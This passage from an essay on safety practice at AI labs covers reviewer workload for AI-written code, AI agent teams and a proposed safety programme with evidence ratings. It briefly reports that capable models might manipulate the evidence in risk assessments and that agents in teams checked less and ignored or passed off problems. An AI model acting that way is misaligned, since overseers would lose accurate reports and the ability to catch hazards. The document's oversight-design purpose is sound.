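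Reviewers' time is limited as well. An engineer who reviews 10 changes a week and spends half an hour on each needs five hours. If the number rises to 20, the engineer must either spend ten hours on reviews or cut each one to 15 minutes. A course on spotting unsafe code would help less in the second case, because engineers can't apply what they know to code they have no time to read. AI tools can do some of the checking. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for concerning behaviour by people or models. But it acknowledges in its policy that highly capable models might manipulate the evidence in a risk assessment, so engineers can't leave all the checking to AI.

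AI agents also work in teams, which can behave less safely than a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the difference on software and consulting tasks to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team checked less, and more often ignored a problem or passed it to another agent. Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team, but group chats and mutual criticism did not.

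This is direct evidence for a lab that runs teams of agents, and naming a safety lead takes little effort. The evidence is only suggestive for teams of people, though people do show a similar effect. In a 1968 experiment by Darley and Latané, participants heard someone who seemed to be having a seizure in another room. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear.

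The experiment with agents shows that a clear assignment can fix inattention, but it doesn't show that a safety lead can win an argument with an executive. Human teams have problems that agents don't. A human safety lead may want a promotion, depend on a work visa or report to the manager who set the launch date. Colleagues may also check less carefully because they assume the lead will catch everything.

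### A programme a lab could adopt

No lab has published a test of its own training, so no part of this programme has strong evidence. "Moderate" means controlled studies in other settings support the part, "weak" means the support comes from correlations, interviews or a different kind of team, and "untested" means the part is only a reasonable idea.

| Element | What the lab would do | Evidence |
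|---|---|---|
| Realistic practice | Each team rehearses an emergency twice a year, such as a model under test reaching the internet | Moderate for safer behaviour, uncertain for accidents |
| Explicit requirements | A named engineer confirms a short list of conditions before each risky test or training run | Moderate for simple tasks, mixed for checklists in general |
| A safety lead for each project | One person has paid time to look for problems and report them | Moderate for teams of AI agents, weak for people |
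| Power to stop | The lead can halt a test, an internal use or a launch unless a senior executive overrules them in writing | Weak |
| A reporting channel with a deadline | Anyone can raise a concern anonymously and gets a reasoned answer within 30 days | Weak |
| A survey of each team | Staff say anonymously whether they would ask for a delay and what they think would happen | Weak |
| Outside review of staff concerns | Evaluators follow a random sample of concerns from the first report to the final decision | Untested |
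| A limit on review work | Engineers who check AI-written code get a maximum number of changes a week | Untested |

An annual online module is not on the list. A lab may need one to meet a legal duty, but the trial of phishing training gives little reason to expect any other benefit.

The rehearsals should include the executives who approve releases. A safety lead could have ten minutes to persuade them to postpone an invented launch, using worrying but incomplete evidence. The executives would practise deciding under pressure, and the engineers would see how their leaders respond to bad news. If the executives joke about the concerns and approve the launch anyway, the exercise could leave the team's safety climate worse than if it had not been held.

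Engineers will rarely use their power to stop work if doing so is embarrassing. A lab can make stopping more ordinary by starting with low-stakes cases. An engineer who halts a test for an hour to check its internet connection loses little, and a manager who thanks the engineer shows everyone else that stopping is acceptable. The lab should record every stop and every written override, and treat a year without stops as a warning sign.

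Survey results also need protection, because in a team of five a manager can often guess who gave the one unhappy answer. An outside organisation should collect the answers, combine the results of small teams, and keep individual results away from anyone who decides on pay. The lab could then compare teams with each other and over time, which fits the finding that a group's shared view is more closely linked to accidents than one person's opinion.

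The limit on review work is untested, but it is the easiest element to test. The lab can plant flaws as described earlier, this time in AI-written changes, and count how many its engineers catch. Suppose they catch 50% when they review 10 changes a week, and the lab fears that this falls to 30% when they review 20. By the calculation used earlier for product launches, the lab would need about 90 planted flaws at each workload to detect the fall reliably. The actual number would be somewhat higher because one engineer's results tend to be alike. A large lab could plant that many in a few weeks, and it would not have to wait until it had a dangerous model to run the test.
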